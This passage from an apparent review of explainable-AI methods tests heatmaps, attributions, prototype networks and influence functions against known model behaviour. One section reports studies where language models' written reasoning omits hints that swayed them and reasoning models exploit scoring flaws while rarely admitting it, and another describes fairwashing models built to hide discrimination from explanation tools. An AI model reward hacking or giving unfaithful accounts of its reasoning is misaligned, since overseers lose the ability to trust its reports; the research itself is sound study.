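The five successes include the maze task from Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment and four kinds of question answering. Most of the 21 failures involved lists or highlights of the features that most influenced the AI's answer, in tasks such as predicting income or reoffending. In the three unclear cases, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, the team beat both the person and the AI working alone. But it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

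Leaving out the unclear cases, the two columns match in all 26 rows. Someone who labelled five of the 26 as verifiable at random would have a 1 in 65,780 chance of choosing exactly the five successes. The match is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but it could come from how the explanations were coded. Fok and Weld do not say how they decided which explanations enabled verification, or whether the coders already knew the results.

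Some of Fok and Weld's coding decisions look debatable. Parrish and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues both gave people written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts. Fok and Weld code the first study as not enabling verification and the second as enabling it, which matches the outcomes. The difference could be real, because people in the second study could interact with the AI, and follow-up questions may help someone check an argument. Still, a person who had not seen the results might have coded both studies the same way.

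The table also lists "no" under verification for Biran and McKeown, although their abstract reports that the justifications helped people tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Their task was predicting stock prices, which nobody can confirm in advance, so "no" is defensible if verification means establishing the answer. But Fok and Weld say that verification is a matter of degree, and by that standard the table should record some verification for this study.

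A third case comes from Fok and Weld's own paper. Their table lists a study by Taesiri and colleagues as unclear and as not enabling verification, but elsewhere they cite the same study as evidence that an explanation can produce complementary performance by exposing a glaring error in the model.

A better test would have people rate the explanations before seeing any results, or use the theory to predict the outcomes of new experiments. Until someone does this, the table shows only that the theory can organise the existing studies, not that it is true.

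### Faithful and useless, unfaithful and decisive

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the person can check the answer. Two hypothetical cases support this view.

A simple bird classifier could multiply each of the 150,000 colour values in a photograph by a fixed weight and add up the results. It would output "Caspian tern" if the total was above zero and "elegant tern" otherwise. If it printed all the weights and a total of 2.3, that explanation would be perfectly faithful. The user could redo the sum and confirm that the classifier added correctly, but she would know no more about the bird than before.

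Suppose a classifier labels whole numbers "prime" or "not prime" from patterns in their digits. It labels 8,051 "not prime", and a separate program adds the explanation "8,051 = 83 × 97". The classifier did not search for factors, so the explanation is unfaithful. But anyone who does the multiplication can see that the label is correct.

Fok and Weld note that people do something similar when they reach an answer by intuition and then construct an argument for it. If the argument is sound and a listener can follow it, it doesn't matter that the speaker reached the answer another way.

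Someone who values faithfulness can reply that users usually make more than one decision. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may help a person learn what an AI can and can't do. They describe experienced photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. These photographers can do better than the camera without proof that a particular setting is wrong. Similarly, if a faithful explanation showed that the bird app relies on sand, the user could stop trusting it on beaches.

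When the user is judging a single decision, though, a visible flaw in the reasoning is weaker evidence against the label than it seems. The label may still be right, and she would then be rejecting a correct answer. If she ignores the app, she has to identify the bird herself, so it has saved her no work. More often, the explanation will show no flaw, because models also make mistakes for reasons that sound credible.

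The theory's main limitation, which Fok and Weld state in their abstract, is that most tasks allow no easy check, whatever the explanation. Two loan applications can be identical in every recorded detail, yet one applicant repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on those details could have shown which applicant would default. Psychologists who study groups distinguish such judgments from puzzles, where a member who finds the solution can demonstrate it to the others if they know enough to recognise that it is correct.

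When an answer can't be checked, Fok and Weld advise relying on whichever of the person and the AI is more likely to be right. Someone who is right 60% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and accepting it was still the right decision if the answer turns out to be wrong. This advice depends on a measured track record and does not need an explanation.

Identifying a tern is more like solving a puzzle than predicting whether a borrower will repay, because the bird already belongs to one species and an ornithologist can recognise it. The beginner lacks the ornithologist's knowledge, so "heavy red bill" gives her nothing she can check. Suppose the app instead gave her instructions to measure the bill's depth and length in her photograph, with a link to an ornithologist's published measurements for both species. If the two ranges didn't overlap and the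 photograph showed the bill clearly from the side, she could discover for herself that the label was wrong, even if the model had never used the bill.

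## Heatmaps and written explanations tested against the model

Few apps give users measurements to check. Developers can more easily add a heatmap or a written explanation to the label. Researchers can test whether such an explanation is faithful without relying on how sensible it looks to people. They change the model in a known way, or plant a cue in its training data, and see whether the explanation changes to match.

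### How Grad-CAM and LIME produce a heatmap

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses numbers from inside a convolutional network, an image classifier that passes small filters over a picture. The last layer of filters produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where its filter's pattern occurs, so one might have high values over red pointed shapes and another over sand. Grad-CAM combines the maps in four steps.

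1. Take the score for one label, such as "Caspian tern", before softmax.
2. For each feature map, calculate how fast the score would rise if the number in a cell rose slightly, and average this over all the cells. The average is that map's weight.
3. Multiply every feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid over the photograph and colour it.

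In symbols, the heat in cell (i, j) is

max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij), with α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s/∂A^k_ij,

where s is the score, A^k is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells.

Suppose the grid has four cells, with the tern's bill in the top right and sand in the bottom two. The bill map has a 4 in the top-right cell and a weight of 0.5. The sand map has a 5 in each bottom cell and a weight of 0.8. The heat is then 2 on the bill and 4 on each patch of sand. Real grids are finer, but a bill may still fit inside one or two cells, and then the heatmap can't separate its thickness from its colour. The fourth step also removes any evidence against the label.

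*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME explains a model's label for one photograph without needing access to the inside of the model.

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives the label.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts those probabilities from which patches are present, using only a few patches (ten in their example) and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
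5. Highlight the patches that raise the probability.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z′) is the formula's prediction from the list of patches present, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original.

Suppose the model gives "Caspian tern" a probability of 0.9 for the whole photograph, 0.8 without the bill, 0.3 without the sand and 0.2 without either. The formula 0.2 + 0.1 × bill + 0.6 × sand fits all four numbers and shows that the sand mattered much more than the bill. But if the probability is 0.9 with both patches and 0.2 in every other case, no formula that adds a fixed amount for each patch fits all four. With equal weight on all four copies, the closest such formula assigns 0.35 to each patch and predicts about 0.38 for a photograph with only the bill, nearly twice the model's actual 0.2.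 Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing users the result.

LIME also can't represent a cause that is spread over the whole picture. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a decision that no set of patches can explain. Evening sun that reddens an entire photograph of a tern would be another such cause.

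Even so, LIME has exposed a fault that did not show in a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This explanation was easy to use because the word obviously has nothing to do with atheism.

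### Scrambling the model

A heatmap that stays the same when the model changes can't faithfully show what the model did. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In one, they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has only memorised its training pictures and does no better than chance on new ones. If a heatmap method depends on what a network has learned, its heatmaps should look different after either change.

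Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which marks each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the scores. Guided Backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every learned number was replaced with a random one. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier. The fault may have been easy to overlook because an outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation for a bird label.

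Two other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, to the photograph. The other method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, both kinds of heatmap still showed the shape of a junco, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone comparing the heatmaps by eye could have missed the change.

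The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing it is not sufficient, because a program that turned the network's numbers into meaningless speckle would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed on tasks built so that each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. The check is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to a newer type of image classifier.

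### A hospital tag planted in the X-rays

A developer usually wants to know something more specific, such as whether her model relies on sand. To test whether heatmaps can show this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on planted cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained one network to sort hand X-rays by bone age, after adding a hospital's "MGH" tag to every training X-ray of a child before puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues, and trained networks on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

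The researchers tested whether each network relied on a cue by adding the cue to images that lacked it. A network counted as relying on the cue if this switched its label to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every cue did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers therefore knew that the correct heatmap for a network that relied on the tag would mark only the tag.

The table gives the average similarity between that ideal heatmap and the ones each method produced for images with the tag. A score of 1 means the heatmaps are identical, and the researchers regard anything above 0.75 as high.

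| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network did not use it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal heatmap with the normal network than with the one that used the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in a dog photograph would therefore have had almost no reason to conclude that her network depended on it. The difference between the two networks was clearer for bone age. None of the four methods reliably revealed a blurred background,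 even to researchers who knew about it.

Heatmaps are even less useful to a developer who doesn't suspect the tag. If she inspects X-rays without one, no heatmap can mark it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of normal and tag-reliant networks on such images and concluded that they would not alert her. Their measurements are less clear-cut. For bone age, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the four methods, so the heatmaps did differ. But she has only one network, so she wouldn't know what a normal heatmap looks like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and is more optimistic that some can help.

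### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Grad-CAM, LIME and the other heatmap methods are forms of *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what anyone can infer from these numbers if the method has two properties. *Completeness* means the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data. *Linearity* means that if a model only adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which divides the difference among the features by a rule from game theory.

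For a model that adds up contributions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the two properties together force the result

attribution of feature j = f_j(x_j) − (average of f_j over the baseline).

This depends on the value of f_j at the input and at the baseline, but not on whether f_j is rising or falling at the input. Suppose the feature is the redness of a bill, with 0 as the baseline and 0.5 for this bird. In one model, the contribution rises from 0 to 2 at redness 0.5 and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 3 at redness 0.25, falls to 2 at 0.5 and keeps falling. Redness gets an attribution of 2 in both models, but a slightly redder bill would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

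Someone who sees only the attribution has to answer the same way about both models. If she answers "rising" with probability p, she is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she had guessed without seeing the attribution. The argument is the same as the one about two worlds with the same label, but with two models that share an attribution.

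An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret, since a feature's contribution can equal its baseline value at a point where it is changing steeply. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero attributions as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The criteria may have had no effect, but that doesn't follow from the attributions.

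The theorem applies to model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For a linear model, the attributions are reliable. The theorem guarantees only that attributions will mislead the user for some models, but Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods also failed on average in experiments on eight standard datasets. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of very small changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for groups of features as a remedy.

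Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether sand affects the label, a developer could edit a photograph to put the same tern on grass, rock and water and see what the classifier outputs. She has to suspect the sand before she can run this test, and the edited photographs may be unlike anything in the training data, but the result bears directly on her question.

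### The right place and the wrong label

A heatmap shows which pixels influenced the classifier, not what the classifier computed from them. Even if the app's heatmap were perfectly faithful and marked the bill, which an ornithologist would also examine, it could mark this slender bill, reddened by evening sun, just as it would mark a real Caspian tern's. If the heatmap marks the bill equally often for right and wrong labels, a marked bill doesn't change the probability that the label is right.

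A heatmap that marked the sand would give her a reason to disregard the label, though not proof that it was wrong.

### A sentence for the tern

A heatmap can show that a bird's bill mattered to a classification, and a written explanation can add that the bill is heavy. Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that writes such explanations. They require an explanation to mention features that are in the picture and that also set the class apart from others. This distinguishes it from a description, which uses only what is in the picture, and from a definition, which uses only facts about the class.

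The second requirement applies to the sentence as a whole. "This is an all black bird with a bright red eye" identifies a Bronzed Cowbird, but "black" and "red eye" each describe other birds too. Training therefore has to score complete sentences as well as each next word.

For the photograph on the beach, a system of this kind might write, "This is a Caspian tern because it has a black cap and a heavy, bright red bill." The bird does have a black cap, but so do elegant terns. A heavy, bright red bill would favour the label, but the bird in the photograph doesn't have one.

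When a label is wrong, the two requirements conflict. A true sentence about this bird's bill would be evidence against "Caspian tern", and a sentence that sets Caspian terns apart from elegant terns would be false of this bird. A system that always met both requirements would have nothing to write for a wrong label, and readers could take the missing explanation as a warning. But the system by Hendricks and colleagues uses image features from a bird classifier. If that classifier mistakes a reddened bill for a Caspian tern's, the sentence is likely to repeat the mistake.

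### Deciding with one map and justifying with another

A written reason can also differ from the model's own grounds for the label. In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) present the Pointing and Justification model, which makes both visible. It answers questions about pictures and then writes a reason. To answer, it divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid and computes an *attention map* of 196 positive weights, one per cell, that add up to 1. Cells with weights near zero contribute almost nothing to the answer. After answering, the model computes a second attention map from the picture, the question and the answer, and uses this map to write the reason.

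When asked what a person in a photograph was doing, the system answered "Skiing". The first map, for the answer, was concentrated on the skis and legs. The written explanation mentioned a snowy hill as well as the skis, and the second map, for that explanation, highlighted different evidence. Park and colleagues conclude that the system need not attend to the same evidence when it decides and when it justifies the decision. They call an account of how it decides *introspective* and an account of how it justifies the decision a *justification*. They think a justification may be clearer to people who know little about neural networks.

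Park and colleagues gave people the correct activity and asked them to complete sentences such as "I can tell the person is juggling because…". The system learned from these completions what reasons a person would give for an answer, not what had produced its own. For visual questions, most versions trained the explaining part while keeping the answering part fixed, so learning to write better reasons could not change the system's answers.

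To test the maps, Park and colleagues had people outline the evidence in 500 images from each of two datasets, then measured how closely the system's maps matched the outlines. A map scores well on this test if it looks sensible to people, which is the standard that Freiesleben and König reject. Comparing the two maps would be more informative. If a tern classifier's first map marked the sand and its second marked the bill, the bill mentioned in the sentence had not decided the label. Even if both maps marked the bill, the sentence could still be wrong to call it heavy.

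Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, tie written text to a model more directly, though the text does not explain any single decision. Their program starts with a short description, has an image generator draw it, and runs the classifier on the image. Language models then revise the description to raise the probability the classifier gives to a chosen label, and the cycle repeats. If descriptions that mention a sandy beach kept scoring high for "Caspian tern", a developer would have reason to suspect that her classifier associates sand with that label, even without seeing its training data. She would still have to check that the sand itself was responsible, since an image generator may draw sand around a tern whether or not the description mentions it.

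### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Language models can write much longer reasons than these systems, often before they give an answer. This text may not show how the model reached the answer. Researchers test whether it does by adding something to the question that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and told them to reason step by step. In one version, the prompt included worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong option, accuracy on 13 kinds of task fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued wrong option, and only one mentioned the cue. The others gave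 reasons why that option was supposedly right.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, ran a similar experiment on models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Among the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

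These figures come from older models, and newer ones could do better or worse. The hints were also simple enough for a model to follow without writing anything down. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps, the model is less able to leave them out.

Hint experiments compare inputs with outputs, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

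That account is unfaithful, but it also proves that the answer is 95. People who see written reasoning as justification can argue that the proof is all a reader needs. They can give the same reply to some of the hint experiments. If a model's written reasoning supports a wrong option, it must contain a false premise or a bad step, and a reader who checks every line will find it without knowing about the professor. Fok and Weld made the same point about arguments people construct after reaching an answer by intuition.

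The reply is sound when the reader can check the argument, but a beginner reading about a tern's bill can't. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to predict what the model will do next. She could read many correct arguments without learning that the model would have given a wrong answer if the professor had hinted at it.

### An answer key for explanations

Adebayo's team could mark heatmaps right or wrong because they had planted the tag themselves. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the correct explanation, so explanations can't be checked directly, just as predicted labels can't be without ground truth. In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) trained a classifier on mushroom records and used LIME and SHAP to identify the most important feature for each of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms. The two methods disagreed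 on 1,527 of them, or 39%, and the data gave no way to tell which method was right.

Yalcin and colleagues generated data for which the correct explanations are known. In one of their examples, each item is a string of eight 0s and 1s, read as four pairs, and a string is positive if the same pair occurs more than twice. The string 11000000 is positive because 00 occurs three times, so the correct explanation is the last six digits. On such data, SHAP's explanations were more accurate than LIME's, and explanations were more accurate when the classifier was more accurate.

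But this key records why the label is correct, not why the classifier produced it. A classifier might count zeros and still label many strings correctly. A faithful explanation of that classifier could name digits that differ from the key's and score lower as a result. In the terms used here, scoring against the key tests whether an explanation would make a good justification. Explanations may have seemed to improve with the classifier because a more accurate classifier is more likely to have learned the actual rule, which the key reflects.

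Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to fixed keys for a similar reason: they think the right explanation should depend on the model. They also reject the common alternative of altering the features an explanation names and measuring how much the output changes. LIME produces its explanations in nearly the same way, so this test tends to favour LIME.

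The paper's method, AXE, tests whether the features named in an explanation are enough to predict the model's output. It works on tables of data, such as loan applications, and scores an explanation method in four steps.

1. For each applicant, take the n features that the explanation ranks as most important.
2. Using only those features, find the k other applicants who are most similar.
3. Predict this applicant's output from the outputs that the model gave those neighbours.
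4. Count how often the prediction matches the model's actual output.

AXE uses the neighbours only to test the explanation, and the user does not need to see them. It needs neither the correct label nor a correct explanation, because it compares the model's outputs only with one another. Suppose a model approves every applicant with an income above a threshold and ignores age. Applicants with similar incomes nearly all get the same output, so "income" scores close to 1. Applicants of similar age get a mix of outputs, so "age" scores lower.

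Rawal and colleagues apply AXE to one patient whom a neural network had classified as diabetic. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP's explanation scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. SHAP counted body mass index against diabetes, while LIME and Integrated Gradients counted it in favour. AXE can't show which is right, because it ranks features by the size of their importance and ignores the sign, so SHAP would still have scored 1.0 with the sign reversed.

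A harder test used models built to deceive explanation methods. Slack and colleagues had shown how to build a model that decides by race or gender on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP creates. The explanation then names a harmless feature and hides the discrimination, which Rawal and colleagues call *fairwashing*. They wrote competing explanations for ten such models, some naming the protected feature and others naming a decoy. AXE ranked the explanations correctly for all ten models, scoring the true ones between 0.955 and 1.000 and the decoys between 0.680 and 0.765. Of two tests based on altering features, one failed on three of the ten models and the other on seven.

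AXE succeeded because it uses only real cases, where nothing about these models' behaviour was hidden. The task was also easy for AXE, because a single feature determined the output and therefore predicted it almost perfectly. If two features nearly always occur together, AXE will give them similar scores even when the model uses only one. Rudin's warning about imitations of COMPAS also applies here, since race can help predict a model's outputs without being one of its inputs.

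*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to a *Rashomon set*, a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently. Two bird classifiers could both label a photograph "Caspian tern", one based on the bill and the other on the sand. Scoring explanations against a fixed key that marks the bill as correct would favor the same explanation for both and hide the difference a developer most needs to see. The paper again reports a 100% success rate against fairwashing, but it uses the same ten comparisons as in 2025, so the result doesn't add independent evidence.

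AXE also ranks only the explanations that someone supplies. To use it on the tern classifier, a developer would first have to turn the photographs into a table, with columns for bill thickness and sand type. She would include the sand column only if she already suspected that sand affected the classifier's predictions.

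## Example-based explanations tested against the model

AXE uses similar cases only to score explanations, whereas an example-based explanation shows them to the user. The app might show her photograph of the tern next to five training photographs labelled "Caspian tern". She is meant to reason that her bird looks like these birds, which are Caspian terns, so hers is probably one too.

Unlike a bare label, the explanation includes the claim that the five birds in the photographs are Caspian terns. People labelled these training photographs, so apart from occasional mistakes, the labels are ground truth for birds that resemble hers. The argument about two worlds still applies if she learns nothing from the photographs. But if all five birds have much deeper bills than hers, she has a new reason to doubt the predicted label.

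Whether the photographs also explain the label depends on how the app found them.

### Neighbours that vote and neighbours found afterwards

An image classifier turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, before it outputs a label. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the list has 2,048 numbers. An app can use the features to find a photograph's nearest neighbours.

1. Compute the features of every training photograph and of the new one.
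2. Measure how far the new list is from each of the others.
3. Show the training photographs with the smallest distances.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a program that gives each image the most common label among its 20 nearest neighbours. On CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the program was right 85.46% of the time, compared with 85.83% for ResNet-50's ordinary output layer.

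When a vote among the nearest labelled cases decides the label, showing those neighbours accurately reports which cases produced it. If the ordinary output layer chooses the label and the app looks up neighbours afterwards, those neighbours played no part in the decision. The two methods use the same features and will often agree, but the output layer can choose a label that few of the neighbours have.

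Even neighbours that voted don't show why the program counted them as similar. In the study, a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, against clouds and blue sky was labelled "parachute" because its neighbours were pictures of parachutes in similar skies. A user can guess that the sky caused the error. Five Caspian terns on sandy beaches would be harder to interpret, because the program could have matched the bill, the sand or both. Nguyen and his co-authors also built two versions that compare small patches and mark the five best-matching pairs. One labelled the ibex correctly, but both were slightly less accurate on birds, at 84.98% and 83.27%.

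### "This looks like that"

A prototype network compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which labels a bird in four steps.

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of features in each cell.
2. The program compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species. A prototype is also a list of features.
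3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell. If d is the distance between the two lists, the similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small number, so a short distance gives a high similarity.
4. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the features of the closest patch from the training photographs of the same species, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. A photograph of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity score of 3.954 with a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

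Chen and colleagues stress that the network uses these comparisons to classify the bird. It does use the 2,000 similarities, but a user sees only a few of them.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented classifier for two kinds of penguin to show how this selection can mislead. The classifier has five prototypes: an emperor's beak, an emperor's yellow neck patch, a black back with a white belly, a royal penguin's beak and a royal penguin's yellow crest. One photograph's similarities to these prototypes are, in order, 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. The weights are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0 for "emperor" and 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15 for "royal". Multiplying each similarity by its weight and adding the results gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the program shows only the strongest match, the explanation is that the bird has a royal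 penguin's beak.

Another photograph has similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal beak is still the strongest match, so the explanation is the same, but the emperor score is now 137 and the label is "emperor penguin". Soria and colleagues propose adding comparisons until they guarantee the label, meaning that no image that meets the same conditions could get a different one. A user would then know that the evidence shown was enough for the network to assign the label, but not whether it was enough to identify the bird correctly, since the guarantee can hold even if the network has bad weights.

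### Similar to whom?

The explanation also assumes that patches the network scores as similar look similar to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found cases where they don't, and cases where patches that look similar to a person are scored as dissimilar. They altered photographs of birds with noise too faint for people to notice. In one photograph, ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head, but after the change it matched the same prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach. ProtoPNet still labelled all the altered photographs correctly.

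The other experiment is closer to ordinary use, since nobody is likely to add such noise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. When they tested the network on birds from those species, similarity to the prototypes was high for compressed photographs and dropped sharply for the originals, which look almost the same to a person. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, but the explanation showed only a patch of a bird.

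*HIVE* (2021) asked people to rate how similar prototypes were to the parts of photographs the network had matched them with. For ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the two correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. A correlation of −0.52 that isn't significant must come from very few data points, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence either way. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that fine-grained ratings of something as vague as similarity are unreliable.

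Some of the mismatch may arise because a single patch is ambiguous. A picture of a red bill could represent its colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) proposes showing several training patches for each prototype, so that users can look for what they share. If every patch showed a red bill but the shapes varied, a user could infer that the prototype represented colour. Showing more patches wouldn't have helped with the JPEG files, because people can barely see what those patches had in common.

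### Evidence from outside the patch

Newer prototype networks often use vision transformers, image classifiers in which every patch of the image exchanges information with every other patch. The features stored for a bird's bill may therefore also contain information about the wings or the sand by the time the network compares them with a prototype.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much five such classifiers rely on this. They processed each region on its own, so the network could use only what was inside it. Accuracy on CUB-200 fell by 33 points for the two least affected classifiers and 82 points for the most affected. Some of this drop may have occurred because the networks had not been trained on isolated regions, so they retrained the last layers under the same restriction. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

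They also painted over a region with a flat colour and measured how much of the original evidence was still attributed to it. In existing models, 75% to 95% remained. With such a model, the app could still report that this bill looks like that bill after someone had painted over the first one.

Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier that processes each part separately and adds up the evidence from single parts and pairs of parts. When a part was painted over, the classifier kept 3% of the evidence for it. Its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part much better than those of the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.34 or less. The designers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that the leak comes from how the networks process images, not from the idea of comparing parts.

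### Training cases that shaped the output

A developer may want to know which training photographs led the network to its label, whether or not they look like the new photograph. She could remove one, retrain the network and see what changes, but doing this for every photograph would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of each removal without retraining.

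Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over n training cases. If the developer gives one case z a little extra weight, the best θ shifts at the rate

−H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where ∇L(z, θ) is the slope of the loss on that case, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. Removing z amounts to giving it an extra weight of −1/n. The loss on a new case x therefore changes by about

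(1/n) ∇L(x, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

If this is positive, removing z would increase the loss on x, so z was helpful.

A simple model shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose the model is the average of 100 measurements, the average is 10, and one measurement is 20. With squared error as the loss, the formula gives an estimate of 9.9 for the average after removing this measurement. The exact answer is 980/99, or about 9.899.

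Koh and Liang compute the loss from the correct label, which a user doesn't have. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the predicted label instead. A positive score then means that removing the training case should lower the model's confidence in its output.

Influence functions identify influential training examples after the model has made its decision, but a developer can check them by retraining the model without those examples. Koh and Liang did this for the 100 most influential examples in a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual effects. The mathematics assumes a simpler kind of model, so the theory doesn't guarantee agreement this close for a neural network.

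The training examples that most influence a prediction need not look like the input. In a test with photographs of dogs and fish, some of the pictures that most helped a network recognise one fish were of dogs. This may be a faithful account of how the network learned, but a user who asks why it labelled her picture a fish would learn little from a photograph of a dog.

An example-based explanation can be much more useful to a developer. Koh and Liang took the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, and trained a model to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many other children. Its weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when they computed how much each training record influenced the prediction for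 one misclassified child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential records.

A fault that comes from many training examples is harder to trace. If half the training photographs of Caspian terns show them on sand, removing one of those photographs would change almost nothing. The developer would want to know the effect of removing all of them, but Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, show that the estimate can be poor for large groups. Their more detailed approximation was more accurate for linear models.

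### Examples that never existed

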